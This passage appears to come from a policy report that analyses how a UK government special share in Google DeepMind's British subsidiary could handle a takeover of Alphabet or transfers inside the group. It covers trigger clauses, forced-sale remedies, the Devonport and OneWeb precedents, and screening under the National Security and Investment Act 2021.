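The immediate-parent trigger covers a sale one level further up, but no higher. To cover higher levels, drafters often add a deemed transfer rule, which treats a change in control of a shareholder as a transfer of its shares. If the rule covers control held "directly or indirectly", a takeover of Alphabet counts as a transfer of the UK company's shares by DeepMind Holdings. The 2015 merger would also count, because Alphabet became an indirect controller of Google Ireland Holdings.

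Checking who sits on the immediate parent's board would not help detect a change in control of Alphabet. Companies House's *DEEPMIND HOLDINGS LIMITED* page lists two individuals as officers: Kenneth Yi, who is also on the UK company's board, and Paul Manicle, a regional controller with an address in Dublin. A new owner of Alphabet could leave both in place for years.

The votes and board triggers both cover a takeover, which is what most people mean by a change of control. Both also give a false alarm for 2015, when Alphabet gained all the votes in Google Inc. and the power to choose its directors.

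Naming the ultimate parent in the clause to avoid such problems would have made things worse in 2015. A clause that named Google Inc. would have raised the same false alarm, and then would not have applied to any later change in control of Alphabet, because Google's direct owner would have stayed the same.

Surprisingly, neither the votes trigger nor the board trigger covers a spin-off of the lab, because nobody gains votes in Alphabet when the lab leaves the group. Both triggers protect against a new owner of Alphabet, but Alphabet could still dispose of the lab without setting off either one.

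None of the four triggers applies if the founders lose control and no one replaces them, because each requires someone to gain shares or power. A drafter can add a test for loss of control, such as the founders' combined votes falling below 50%. But the founders' majority could end because of a death or a gift to charity, and a minister can hardly refuse consent to either. A duty to notify the minister would fit such an event better than a veto.

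### A combined trigger

A better clause would combine several tests:

```
A trigger event happens if:

(a) the UK company stops being a direct or indirect subsidiary
    of the ultimate parent;

(b) a person, or people acting together, gains more than 25% or
    more than 50% of the votes in the ultimate parent, or the
    power to appoint most of its directors; or

(c) Larry Page and Sergey Brin together cease to hold more than
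    50% of the votes in the ultimate parent.

"Ultimate parent" means the company at the top of the group
immediately before the event.

Paragraph (b) does not apply when a new company goes on top of
the group, if the same people have the same share of the votes
in the new company as they had in the old one.
```

Paragraph (a) covers the spin-off and the forced sale, whichever company in the chain changes hands. Paragraph (b) covers a takeover. It needs the 50% threshold as well as the 25% one because each founder already has more than 25%, so a transfer between them would not make either cross the lower threshold. Paragraph (c) covers deaths and gradual sales.

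The exemption covers the 2015 reorganisation, when Google's shareholders kept the same votes in Alphabet. The 2019 change doesn't need an exemption, because the UK company remained a subsidiary of Alphabet and nobody gained votes in Alphabet. The exemption must apply to paragraph (b) alone. If it applied to the whole clause and depended only on whether Alphabet's shareholders had stayed the same, Alphabet could sell the lab to anyone, since selling a subsidiary doesn't change who owns the parent.

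The clause would still not cover a 5% government stake, even one with a veto over Alphabet's decisions. A drafter could extend it to cover any right to veto or direct the ultimate parent's decisions, but ordinary lenders often have such rights, so the minister might receive many notices about bank loans. The clause also would not cover the break-up in which Alphabet keeps the lab but loses the data centres.

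The minister's officials could check the voting figures themselves. Alphabet's annual proxy statement lists the founders' holdings, and US law requires directors to report their share dealings between statements. Brin's gifts of 19 February 2026, for example, were public within about a week.

The British register of company controllers would be much less useful. It generally lists the nearest company in the chain that has British disclosure duties or a listing on a recognised exchange. The UK company's entry at Companies House originally skipped the Irish company and listed Alphabet. Since the 2019 reorganisation it has listed DeepMind Holdings, so it would not change if someone bought Alphabet.

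## What a special shareholder can do after the parent changes hands

Suppose that a buyer acquires Alphabet without the British government's agreement, and that this triggers the minister's rights under the UK company's articles. The articles bind only the company and its members, so the minister can use those rights against DeepMind Holdings, the immediate parent, which owns the company's one ordinary share, but not against Alphabet or its buyer.

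Articles could impose at least five consequences:

| Consequence | Who acts | When | Price | Effect on DeepMind Holdings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | DeepMind Holdings tells the minister | When it learns of a deal | None | It must answer questions about the buyer |
| Deemed transfer | Nobody; it is automatic | When control changes | Depends on the clause it activates | The articles treat it as having transferred its share |
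| Suspended votes | Nobody, or the minister by notice | When control changes, or on notice | None | It keeps the share and the dividends but cannot vote |
| Government directors | The minister appoints them | After control changes | None | It loses some or all of its control over the board |
| Forced sale | The minister demands it | After a valuation | Usually fair value | It loses the share and receives the money |

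DeepMind Holdings would have had to vote for these terms when the government took its special share, unless Parliament imposed them by statute. Alphabet would probably not agree to very harsh terms.

### Notice and deemed transfers

If DeepMind Holdings had a duty to notify the minister of a deal, its notice would probably come too late to serve as a warning. Alphabet is a listed company, and listed companies keep merger talks secret because anyone who knows about them could trade on the information. The officers of DeepMind Holdings might well learn about the deal from the news. The minister could get earlier notice only if Alphabet itself promised to give it.

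The duty is more useful after the announcement, when the minister needs to know who is behind the buyer. The articles of Devonport Royal Dockyard gave the Ministry of Defence a right to this kind of information. But when Babcock bought the dockyard's immediate parent in 2007, the articles did not bind Babcock because it was not a member of the dockyard company. So in the sale contract, KBR's *Agreement relating to the sale and purchase of the entire issued share* (2007), Babcock promised to answer the ministry's questions about itself and anyone connected with it, and the sellers promised to make sure the answers reached the ministry.

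The articles have to specify what follows from a deemed transfer, for example that DeepMind Holdings must offer its share to the minister, because a deemed transfer has no effect by itself. The directors of many private companies can keep out an unwelcome buyer by refusing to register it as a shareholder. But that power would not help if Alphabet were sold, because Alphabet's buyer would never ask to join the UK company's register.

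### Suspended votes and government directors

If DeepMind Holdings lost its vote, nobody could pass an ordinary shareholders' resolution at the UK company, because no other share has a vote. A suspension alone would therefore leave the existing directors, whom Alphabet's group chose, in charge and make them harder to remove. They could probably also appoint more directors, because the standard articles for British private companies let a board do so.

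Someone else therefore has to cast the parent's votes while they are suspended. At Rolls-Royce Holdings, the votes on a foreign investor's excess shares pass to the chairman of the meeting. That works in a company with many other shareholders and an independent board, but the chairman of a meeting of the UK company would probably be a manager from the group. It would be better for the articles to give the votes to the special shareholder during the suspension, or to let the minister appoint directors without a vote.

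A company with one voting shareholder can change its board by written resolution in a few minutes. If the suspension began only when the minister served a notice, DeepMind Holdings could install a new board first. An automatic suspension would prevent that.

A majority of government-appointed directors could refuse to approve a new service agreement or a sale of assets, and could demand the money that other Alphabet companies owe the UK company. However, they would owe their duties to the company, so they could not simply follow the minister's instructions. They also could not make Google's employees work for the UK company or make Google's data centres run its experiments.

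### A forced sale

At BAE Systems and Rolls-Royce Holdings, the directors force the sale of excess foreign holdings. This would work poorly in a wholly owned subsidiary, because the directors would be selling the share owned by the company that appointed them. The minister therefore needs the power to start the sale, choose the buyer and name someone who can sign the transfer if DeepMind Holdings refuses.

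The price is hard to set because the UK company's profits come from its owner's group. In 2024 its turnover exceeded its administrative expenses by about £211 million. If an accountant assumed that Alphabet would keep buying research and valued the company at, for illustration, ten times that profit, the value would be about £2.1 billion. If the accountant assumed that Alphabet would stop, the value would be little more than the debts the company could collect. The articles should specify which assumption applies, because the government could otherwise pay £2 billion for contracts that end the next day.

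A sale at fair value also compensates the new owner of Alphabet, because the money goes to DeepMind Holdings, which the new owner controls. The new owner loses a subsidiary but, if the valuation is right, is no worse off financially. A price below fair value would be a stronger deterrent, but Alphabet would be less likely to accept it in the articles and more likely to challenge it in court.

A drafter could combine these consequences as follows:

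DeepMind Holdings must tell the minister within two business days of learning of an agreement that would lead to a trigger event.

2. From the date of that agreement, nobody may change the UK
   company's directors or articles without the minister's consent.

3. If the trigger event happens without the minister's consent:

   (a) the ordinary share's votes pass to the special share at once;

   (b) the minister may appoint a majority of the directors; and

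(c) the minister may, within 12 months, require DeepMind Holdings
       to sell the ordinary share at fair value to a buyer the
       minister names.

4. If DeepMind Holdings does not sign the transfer, a person whom the
   minister names may sign it instead.
```

The minister also needs a way to settle with Alphabet's new owner. Rolls-Royce Holdings offers a useful model. Its board can, with the special shareholder's approval, make regulations that switch off or modify most of the protected articles from a chosen date or on chosen conditions. A similar provision would let the minister and the new owner agree to restore the votes in stages without rewriting the articles.

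### A takeover of Alphabet, from announcement to completion

A large American takeover usually takes many months from announcement to completion. The buyer typically sets up a new company that merges into the target, which survives as the buyer's subsidiary. This table follows such a deal and assumes the UK company has the sample clause.

| Stage | What happens at Alphabet | What the minister can do |
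|---|---|---|
| Secret talks | A few directors and advisers negotiate | Nothing, because nobody has told the minister |
| Announcement | Alphabet and the buyer sign and publish a merger agreement | Ask about the buyer; block changes to the UK company's board and articles |
| Shareholder vote | Alphabet's shareholders vote; the founders can decide the result | The same |
| Approvals | Regulators in several countries review the deal | The same, apart from any powers under other laws |
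| Completion | Alphabet files a merger certificate in Delaware and its shares become cash or shares in the buyer | Use the special share's new votes |
| Afterwards | The buyer replaces Alphabet's board | Appoint directors; demand a sale of the ordinary share |

The merger needs no vote, signature or consent from DeepMind Holdings or the UK company at any stage. An English court could order either company to obey the articles, but that would not hold up the merger. Even if the minister could force the sale of the UK company's ordinary share before completion, the buyer would still acquire Alphabet, without the UK company.

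The strongest rights also take effect last, because under the combined trigger in the previous section a takeover counts only when someone gains the votes or the power to appoint the board. A proxy might bring that date forward. Buyers often ask large shareholders to promise their support when the deal is announced, and if Page and Brin gave the buyer a proxy over their 52.7% of the votes, the buyer might count as having gained those votes months before completion. The drafter should decide whether the trigger should apply that early.

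When a deal is announced, freezing the board and the articles is more proportionate than imposing every consequence immediately. Imposing them all has the advantage that Alphabet can still abandon the deal, but many announced deals fail, and the UK company would then have lost its normal management for nothing. A freeze does little harm if the deal collapses.

The minister's bargaining power comes from the months between announcement and completion. British companies' articles are public, so the buyer's lawyers will find the clause. Merger agreements list the approvals needed before completion, and a buyer that wanted the UK company to keep running normally could add the minister's consent to the list. The minister could then ask for something in return, such as promises about where research takes place. Alphabet's shareholders would also want the matter settled, because they would be paid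 only at completion.

A buyer that didn't care about the UK company would leave the minister's consent out of the deal's conditions and complete the purchase without it. The minister's leverage therefore depends on how much the buyer would lose if the government carried out its threat.

### If the government took the ordinary share

Based on figures for the end of 2024, the buyer of Alphabet would not lose much. The UK company's assets are mostly debts owed by other Alphabet companies. Nearly a third of the assets are tax refunds the government owes, so if the government bought the share, it would partly be paying for money it already owes.

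The government would not get the researchers or the computers, and it probably would not get Gemini's weights. Google LLC would have no reason to renew its assurance of financial support for the UK company once it had left the group. If Alphabet also stopped buying research from the company, its turnover would fall to zero.

The company might still have useful rights, such as ownership of older inventions or a notice period before its customers could leave. These rights depend on contracts that are not public. The government could also try to hire the researchers itself, but it could do that without owning the UK company.

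Losing the UK company would mainly be an administrative problem for Alphabet's new owner, which could replace it with a new British subsidiary and sign the same service agreements. The confusion might last for months, and some researchers might leave, so a threat to take over the company has some value. But the threat would be much more serious if the company employed the researchers and had secure rights to the models and computers.

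### Halliburton and the Devonport dockyard

Devonport Royal Dockyard did have a workforce and physical assets of its own when the company at the top of its group decided to sell. In November 2006 the chain above it looked like this:

```
Halliburton                        US oil services group
|
KBR                                engineering and military services
|  51%                             (Balfour Beatty and Weir: 24.5% each)
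|
Devonport Management Limited       the immediate parent
|
Devonport Royal Dockyard Limited   the ministry held one special share
```

Halliburton planned to sell a minority of KBR's shares on the New York Stock Exchange and later pass the rest to its own shareholders. *UK docks fear over KBR flotation* (Bowler, 2006) reported that the dockyard was the only place equipped to refit and refuel Britain's nuclear submarines, and that the Ministry of Defence doubted KBR could afford to run it properly without Halliburton's support.

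On 13 November the ministry asked KBR to withdraw the share sale and give it until the end of the month to analyse KBR's finances. KBR disclosed in its annual report for 2006 that the ministry had also warned that if the sale went ahead, the ministry would have "little option" but to use its powers to protect the country's essential security interests.

Halliburton went ahead, and KBR's shares began trading three days after the request. A ministry official called the decision "just not cricket", according to *BAE finds clear blue water in bid to win Devonport yard* (Foley, 2007).

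KBR's shares sold at $17, the top of the forecast range, and closed their first day at $20.75, according to BATTLESPACE Updates' *KBR soars on debut* (2006). Investors bought them even though Halliburton had disclosed the ministry's request in an emergency filing with the US securities regulator, and KBR had made almost half of its operating profit at Devonport in the first nine months of the year. They may have thought that the ministry was bluffing or, if it wasn't, that KBR would get a fair price for its stake.

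Halliburton also had a good reason not to wait. The Financial Times editorial *Defence of the realm* (2006) argued that refusing to wait was right for Halliburton's shareholders. The ministry's analysis might have been unfavourable, or Halliburton might have had to give a guarantee, and either would have made the share sale harder.

### The ministry's powers at Devonport

The ministry's powers closely resembled the remedies in the sample clause. According to KBR, the ministry could take away the votes on Devonport Management's shares in the dockyard, and might also be able to remove the directors Devonport Management had appointed. In either case, Devonport Management would keep its economic interest. The ministry could also take control of the dockyard at any time and sell Devonport Management's shares on its behalf at fair value. An international accountancy firm chosen by the ministry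 would set the price, and KBR was unsure whether it could challenge the valuation.

All of these powers applied to Devonport Management, two levels below Halliburton, and not to the KBR shares that Halliburton was selling. The ministry could therefore punish the sale but had no apparent way to prevent it.

The ministry could act whenever it considered action to be in the essential security interests of the United Kingdom, not only when votes or shares crossed a threshold. A voting threshold would not have helped in November 2006, because Halliburton still owned 81% of KBR after the share sale and nobody had gained control. A test based on the ministry's own judgement could cover a parent whose finances were getting worse, even without a change of control.

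When a minister has such a broad test but only drastic remedies, the remedies may be too drastic for the events that actually happen. The ministry would have had to justify seizing a dockyard because the company that owned 51% of the dockyard's immediate parent had sold some shares. The dockyard was still working normally, and the ministry had not finished studying KBR's accounts.

A private contract strengthened the ministry's threat. If the ministry used its powers, KBR would be in default under its agreement with Balfour Beatty and Weir, the other shareholders in Devonport Management. They could then buy KBR's stake at its net asset value or its market value, whichever was lower. KBR believed the net asset value might be much lower than the market value. So although the ministry could sell only at fair value, KBR could have received considerably less.

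KBR stood to lose a large share of its profit. In 2006 the dockyard business produced 9% of KBR's revenue but 35% of its operating income ($86 million of $246 million).

### Special share or contract

It is unclear whether the ministry's powers came from the special share or from a contract. KBR's annual report describes them without attributing them to either. The 2007 KBR sale contract shows that the ministry had both kinds of right. It mentions the special share and the Principal Agreement, the 1997 agreement under which the private owners had acquired the dockyard.

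The power over votes more likely came from the special share. That share now gives the Defence Secretary the right to overrule the ordinary shareholders in extreme circumstances, which is very close to making their shares non-voting. Articles can also authorise a forced sale of shares, so the power to take control and sell could have come from the special share too.

However, the power of sale could equally have been in the Principal Agreement. Its parties included the dockyard, the owners of Devonport Management and Halliburton Company, so it could bind companies that the articles could not. Press reports do not settle which document contained the power. DefenceTalk's *MOD to carry out risk analysis of KBR sale* describes the ministry as "permitted by law" to analyse the risks of the share sale, which could refer to either the articles or the agreement.

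Halliburton, the ultimate parent, had signed a contract with the ministry, and parent companies in the owners' groups had given guarantees. Yet in November 2006 the ministry asked for a delay rather than refusing consent, which suggests that the contract gave it no veto over a sale of KBR's shares. For a special share in a lab, a promise from the ultimate parent likewise helps only if it covers the event that eventually happens.

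### Why KBR sold its stake

KBR left Devonport within eight months of the share sale. It gave the ministry the financial information it wanted, discussed reducing or selling its stake, and supported a search for bidders. On 10 May 2007 KBR, Balfour Beatty and Weir agreed to sell Devonport Management to Babcock for £350 million. The sale closed on 28 June, according to KBR's *Unaudited Pro Forma Condensed Consolidated Financial Statements* (2007).

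This was another change of control above the dockyard. Babcock bought the shares in Devonport Management, which kept its own shares in the dockyard. Under the sale contract, the ministry kept the special share.

On a simple reading, the ministry lost in November but had won by the summer. Foley supports this reading, describing KBR as "cornered" into considering bids after the dispute. KBR also treated losing its stake on poor terms as a serious risk, which gave it a reason to find a buyer the ministry would accept.

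The sale has other possible explanations. Balfour Beatty and Weir were willing sellers. KBR's chief executive said the dockyard was outside the company's core business, and the ministry already wanted the main British dockyards to consolidate in order to cut costs, as Defense Industry Daily reported. Babcock ran the Faslane submarine base and owned the yard at Rosyth, so it had a commercial reason to buy Devonport whether or not the ministry had quarrelled with Halliburton.

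The price suggests that KBR did not sell in a panic. In January, Foley reported that BAE Systems was preparing a bid that could value Devonport at up to £200 million. Four months later, Babcock paid £350 million. KBR's share of the proceeds was about $350 million, and its estimated gain was $93 million, according to PortNews' *KBR announces completion of DML Shipyard sale* (2007).

The ministry's threat probably hastened a sale that several companies already had reasons to want, but it could not make Halliburton wait even two weeks. A minister dealing with a takeover of Alphabet should expect the same difficulty with timing and would have less to threaten with, because the UK company has no equivalent of a dockyard.

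### OneWeb's special share

OneWeb, a British company whose low-orbit satellites provide internet connections, is a closer match for a lab with a foreign parent. The UK government invested $500 million in OneWeb in 2020 and also has a special share, a single "B" share, according to de Selding in *With Eutelsat OneWeb investment, UK government’s ‘golden share’ has new meaning*.

Eutelsat, a French satellite operator listed in Paris, took over OneWeb in 2023. It paid in its own shares, and the plan gave OneWeb's shareholders half of the enlarged Eutelsat. Eutelsat (2022) called the deal a combination. The UK government exchanged its ordinary shares in OneWeb for shares in the French parent but kept its special share in the British subsidiary.

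Most of the rights that the UK government described in *OneWeb merger with Eutelsat* (2022) concern what OneWeb does. They include rights over the network's security standards and its use for national security. Britain would remain the preferred location for future launches, and OneWeb would prefer British manufacturers on commercial terms. The government did not list a veto over who owns Eutelsat.

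Security requirements attached to a special share can survive a takeover of the parent even without a change-of-control trigger. If OneWeb must meet a security standard, it must do so whoever owns its parent. The government can therefore have some influence over the network without threatening a forced sale. A special share in an AI lab could also cover security standards, although these would be of little use if another company ran the lab's servers.

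The British government also had more bargaining power than a special share alone would have given it, because it was one of OneWeb's main shareholders and the merger needed approval under British investment-screening law. It owns no ordinary shares in DeepMind Holdings or the UK company, so it would have no stake to exchange in a sale of Alphabet.

### France's larger stake in Eutelsat

In June 2025 Eutelsat announced a plan to raise €1.35 billion from the French state and other existing shareholders. The plan would raise the French state's stake to 29.65%, making it the largest shareholder in Eutelsat, which is the parent of a company in which Britain has a special share. The situation would be similar if the US government took a stake in Alphabet while Britain held a special share in Alphabet's UK subsidiary.

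It is unclear whether the rise in France's stake in Eutelsat gave the UK any rights under its special share. In *Eutelsat Investment Update*, a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Peter Kyle (2025) confirmed as technology secretary that the UK retained the rights it had negotiated in 2023. He did not mention France's new percentage or any British consent to it. The government had listed rights in 2022. If that list was complete, the rise triggered none of them, because none depended on Eutelsat's ownership. But the government introduced the list with "They include", so there may be an unpublished clause about ownership.

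Assuming France's votes matched its shares, a trigger at 25% of the parent's votes, like the example in the previous section, would have covered the French increase, but a trigger at 30% would not have. French takeover rules generally require anyone who passes 30% of a listed company to bid for the rest, so investors have a reason to stop just below that figure. A drafter who copied the 30% threshold from takeover law could miss those stakes.

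The UK invested €163 million in the fundraising, which brought the total to €1.5 billion. It evidently did not oppose the fundraising. Its investment was about 10.9% of the new money, almost exactly the 10.89% stake that Kyle wanted to preserve. Eutelsat also made commitments on jobs, opportunities for university students and priority access for the government in certain contracts.

The UK had to spend that money to keep its stake in the parent, Eutelsat, from being diluted. Its special share in OneWeb required no further investment, because issuing new Eutelsat shares did not change the number of OneWeb shares or their rights.

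## How screening law reaches a parent's sale and transfers inside a group

A special share binds a company and its shareholders, so it gives a minister no rights against whoever buys the group's ultimate parent. Investment-screening law can apply to that buyer directly. Under the *National Security and Investment Act 2021*, British ministers can review an acquisition that may harm national security and then clear it, attach conditions, block it or order the buyer to undo it. They can do this without holding a share in the target or having an agreement with its owner.

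The Act came fully into force on 4 January 2022 and does not cover acquisitions completed before 12 November 2020. The Investment Security Unit administers it. The unit moved from the Cabinet Office to the business department in summer 2026, according to the law firm BCLP's article *UK Investment Screening* (2026).

### How a buyer gains control of a company

The government can review a "trigger event", which happens when someone gains control of a qualifying entity or a qualifying asset. Any British company is a qualifying entity. A foreign company qualifies only if it carries on activities in the UK or supplies goods or services to people there.

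Someone gains control of an entity by acquiring a right or interest that has at least one of these results:

- Their shareholding passes 25%, passes 50% or reaches 75%.
- Their percentage of the votes crosses one of the same thresholds.
- They gain votes that let them pass or block any class of resolution governing the entity's affairs.
- They become able to influence the entity's policy materially, and could not do so before.

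Material influence has no fixed shareholding threshold. The guidance *Check if you need to tell the government about an acquisition* gives the example of an investor whose 20% stake makes it the largest shareholder and whose expertise influences the other shareholders. Contractual rights can matter too, and the government's list of *Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021* includes those that Emirates Telecommunications Group gained under a "strategic relationship agreement" with Vodafone.

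### Tracing control down the chain

Schedule 1 to the Act deals with indirect holdings. If A has a majority stake in B, it treats A as holding whatever B holds, and the same rule applies at each level below. A majority stake usually means most of the votes, but it can also mean the right to appoint most of the board, control of most of the votes through an agreement with other members, or dominant influence over the company.

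In one of the guidance's examples, A buys 51% of B, which owns 51% of C, which owns 26% of D. If profits passed up the chain in proportion to these stakes, A would receive less than 7% of D's:

```
0.51 x 0.51 x 0.26 = 0.068
```

But A has a majority stake in B, and B has one in C, so the Act treats A as holding all of C's 26% of D. This puts A over the 25% threshold in D. The last stake in the chain, C's stake in D, does not need to be a majority.

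A buyer of the whole of Alphabet would have a majority stake at every level down to the UK company, so the buyer's indirect holding in the UK company would rise from nothing to 100%. The number and location of the companies in between would make no difference.

The rule is less useful against someone who buys 30% of Alphabet's votes. Because that is not a majority, the investor would not be treated as indirectly holding Alphabet's interests in its subsidiaries unless it had dominant influence over Alphabet. The government would then have to show that the investor had gained control of Alphabet and that Alphabet is a qualifying entity. A pure holding company could argue that only its subsidiaries do business in Britain.

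The government has intervened in a similar case. *Publication of Notice of Final Order* (2022), from BEIS, then the business department, concerned a planned investment by Sichuan Development Holding in Ligeance Aerospace Technology, the Chinese parent of the British aerospace company Gardner. The order relied on the 25% shareholding threshold at Ligeance, two levels above the risk it addressed.

The department allowed the investment on several conditions. Gardner had to limit the information it shared with its parent and the new investor. The parent and the investor had to give up their representatives on the subsidiary's board, and a government observer had to join it. The companies also had to notify the government when assets moved from the British companies to the parent or the investor. The government obtained these terms, which resemble those of a strict special share, without owning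 such a share.

### Mandatory notice for AI companies

Buyers must notify the government of some acquisitions and wait for approval. The *National Security and Investment Act 2021 (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities)* (2021) regulations list the activities that trigger this duty in 17 areas of the economy, including AI (Schedule 3). The duty applies only if the target carries on a listed activity in the UK and the buyer crosses a share or voting threshold or gains the power to pass or block resolutions. A buyer that gains only material influence does not have to notify.

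Schedule 3 covers AI research and development only for three purposes: identifying or tracking objects, people or events; advanced robotics; and cyber security. Google DeepMind works in all three fields, so the UK company almost certainly qualifies if it does any of that work in Britain. A lawyer might argue that it does not qualify because it has no employees, but a company whose entire income comes from research would struggle to deny that it carries on research.

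In its consultation response, *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026), the government says it plans to narrow the schedule to focus on companies that create or modify AI systems and to exclude users of licensed systems. A frontier lab would still be covered because it creates AI systems.

A notifiable acquisition completed without approval is void. Completing one without approval is also a crime, unless there is a reasonable excuse, and is punishable by up to five years in prison. The civil penalty can reach £10 million or 5% of the business's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

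The government has so far been lenient with companies that complete deals without approval. *It's that time of the year again* (Mitchell, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) counts 42 potential offences of this kind in the year to March 2026. The government imposed no penalties and required only reassurance that the companies had taken steps to prevent a repeat. Most of these cases were probably minor, so they are weak evidence of how the government would treat a deliberate breach by a large company.

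It is also unclear what "void" would mean for a takeover of Alphabet. The merger would take effect under Delaware law, and DeepMind Holdings would own the UK company's share before and after it. A British court could refuse to recognise the buyer's control of the UK company but could not give Alphabet's former shareholders their shares back.

### How long the government has

In the year to March 2026, the government took an average of 11 working days to accept a mandatory notification as complete. Once it accepts a notification, it has 30 working days to clear the acquisition or call it in for a detailed assessment. The assessment can take another 30 working days, and the government can add 45 more. A difficult case could therefore take 116 working days, or a little over five months. Requests for information can pause these periods, and the parties can agree to a further extension.

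If nobody notifies an acquisition, the government can call it in only within six months of becoming aware of it and within five years of its taking place. Section 2 of the *National Security and Investment Act 2021* removes the five-year limit for an acquisition that had to be notified but was completed without approval.

Undoing a completed deal can take much longer than reviewing one. BCLP describes how FTDI Holding, which had Chinese state-affiliated investors, bought 80.2% of a British chip company in December 2021. The government called the deal in nearly two years later and ordered a sale a year after that. FTDI Holding lost a court challenge, and the government did not approve a new buyer for the stake until July 2026.

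The government can also call in arrangements that are "in progress or contemplation", so it can act before a deal completes. A signed merger agreement would easily qualify. If an agreement only gives someone the option of acquiring control later, the test depends partly on how likely they are to do so.

### Applying the Act to a buyer of Alphabet

Under the articles in the previous section, the minister's strongest rights would take effect only after a takeover of Alphabet was complete, but the Act would let the government decide on the deal before completion. The buyer would have to notify the government of its indirect acquisition of the UK company, and one notification might also cover Google's other British companies. The buyer would almost certainly make British approval a condition of the merger, as buyers do with competition clearance.

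The buyer's identity would matter a great deal. Mitchell and colleagues report that Chinese investors were associated with 2% of accepted notifications in 2025–26 but 30% of call-ins. The figures for US investors were 28% and 23%. The government had blocked only eight deals under the Act by September 2026, according to BCLP. An American buyer of Alphabet would probably get approval, perhaps with conditions.

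*Acquisition of David Brown Santasalo SARL by Stellex Capital Management LLC* (2023) gives an example of such conditions. Stellex, a US investment firm, was buying the Luxembourg parent of a British manufacturer that supplied the Ministry of Defence. The government worried that the new owner might move the British plant abroad or reduce its output. It allowed the sale but required the buyer's acquisition company to maintain supplies to critical defence programmes and keep the necessary capability in the UK.

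A similar order for Google DeepMind could require the buyer to keep certain research in London, protect model weights to an agreed standard and report transfers to other group companies. It would be harder to enforce than an order covering a factory, where an inspector can check that the gear-making machines are still there. A lab can keep its offices and most of its staff while its important projects move elsewhere.

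### Applying it to the founders

The Act does not cover a gradual loss of control by Page and Brin. If they sold their shares to thousands of investors, they would lose their majority, but nobody else would gain control of Alphabet, so there would be no trigger event.

However, if one founder passed all his class B shares to the other, the recipient would gain a majority of Alphabet's votes and, through Schedule 1, an indirect 100% holding in the UK company. The transfer could therefore need a British minister's approval, even though it would be a private transfer between two Americans.

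The Act requires an acquisition, and whether a founder's death leads to one could depend on what happens to his votes. If his shares became class A shares, the surviving founder's percentage of the votes would rise, but the survivor would have acquired nothing. If the survivor took over the dead founder's votes under an earlier arrangement, he would acquire voting rights and have a temporary majority. Section 6 removes the duty to notify when compliance would be impossible, which probably covers an unexpected death, but the government could still call the event in.

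| Event at Alphabet | Trigger event? | Mandatory notice? |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer acquires the whole company | Yes | Yes |
| An investor buys 30% of the votes | Yes, if Alphabet itself qualifies | Probably not |
| One founder passes all his class B shares to the other | Yes | Yes |
| A founder dies and his shares become class A | No | No |
| A founder dies and the other takes over his votes | Probably | Probably not |
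| The founders sell gradually, with no successor | No | No |

The end of the founders' majority would still matter for later acquisitions. A 20% stake gives an investor little say while the two founders can outvote everyone else, but it could give material influence over a company with scattered shareholders. The government might then be able to call in a purchase that would not have qualified while the founders held their majority.

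A US government stake in Alphabet would be harder to classify. Five per cent of the shares would not cross any threshold. A preferred share with vetoes over a few specified decisions would not count as voting rights, because the Act counts only votes on all or substantially all matters. The British government would have to argue that the vetoes gave the US material influence over Alphabet's policy, and it might have diplomatic reasons not to.

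### Code, data and weights as assets

The trigger events described so far involve control of companies. The Act also covers control of assets, so it applies to asset transfers between Alphabet companies even when no shares change hands.

Qualifying assets include land, movable property, and "ideas, information or techniques" with industrial, commercial or other economic value. The Act's examples of the last group include source code, algorithms, databases, software and trade secrets. A lab's code and training data fit easily. The Act does not mention model weights, but its list is not exhaustive, and weights that cost a great deal of money to produce are information with economic value. The definition covers them whether or not copyright protects them.

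Information must also have a link to the UK, which it has if someone uses it in connection with activities there or with supplying goods or services to people there. Google supplies Gemini to UK customers, so the model's weights should qualify even if Google LLC owns them and keeps every copy in the United States. A disposal clause in the UK company's articles would not cover weights that Google LLC owns. An unreleased model that only staff in California use might fall outside both the screening law and the clause.

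The government uses its powers over assets. The only deal it blocked in 2025–26 was a Chinese-backed venture's purchase of tangible and intangible assets from Versarien, a British graphene company, according to *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*, a commentary from the defence think tank RUSI. In August 2026 the government published a decision on Lace Lithography's purchase from the University of Birmingham of patent applications and know-how for making advanced chips (Cabinet Office, *Acquisition of patent applications and associated know-how for intellectual property*, 2026).

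### When a sister company gains control of an asset

A person gains control of an asset by acquiring a right or interest that lets them use it, or direct how others use it, more than before. No percentage threshold applies, and the person does not need to become the owner. Under the guidance, a contractual right to use equipment is enough.

If the lab, D, gives its sister company, E, a copy of its weights and permission to train them further, this is a trigger event because E can now do something it could not do before. This is so even though D keeps the weights and can still use them as before. If E already had permission to run the model and then received the right to alter it, that would also be a trigger event, because the Act's definition of "use" includes alteration. The asset rules do not exempt transfers between companies with the same ultimate parent.

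The rules are weaker in practice than this suggests, mainly because acquirers do not have to notify the government of asset acquisitions. E could receive the weights without telling anyone outside the group, and after five years the government could no longer call the transfer in. Even if officials learned of it, they would need reasonable grounds to suspect a risk to national security. Those grounds may be hard to find when files move between two companies that Alphabet already controls.

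Existing contracts could also keep later transfers outside the rules. E gains control only if it can do more than before. If a service agreement already gave E full rights over everything D produced, receiving a copy of the model later might not add to those rights. The relevant event would then be the signing of the agreement or the creation of the model. A group with broad internal licences could therefore move files without a new trigger event each time.

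The rules also do not cover people, because people are not land, property or information. E can therefore hire all of D's staff without acquiring a qualifying asset, unless it also takes code or trade secrets.

Ministers could close part of this gap without a new Act. Section 6 lets them make regulations that extend mandatory notice to specified kinds of asset, such as the weights of models above a certain size. But the UK company may pass research results to other Alphabet companies every day, so a rule that covered every transfer would require approval for the lab's ordinary work. A rule limited to the first transfer of a frontier model to a company outside an approved list would be more workable.

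### Internal reorganisations

Transfers of companies within a group require notice, at least for now. In the example in *Check if you need to tell the government about an acquisition*, TopCo A owns MidCo B and MidCo C, and MidCo B transfers its 100% holding in Company D to MidCo C. Although TopCo A controls Company D before and after the transfer, MidCo C has gained control of Company D and needs approval if Company D's work is on the mandatory list.

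The government reasons that a new company in the chain could give a hostile actor a way to interfere with the subsidiary, particularly if the owner at the top is passive. It accepts that this will be rare.

DeepMind Holdings became the UK company's direct owner in 2019, before the Act applied. The same step would need approval today, as would the 2015 reorganisation that put Alphabet above Google Inc. In both cases, the Act would produce the kind of false alarm that the combined trigger in an earlier section was meant to avoid.

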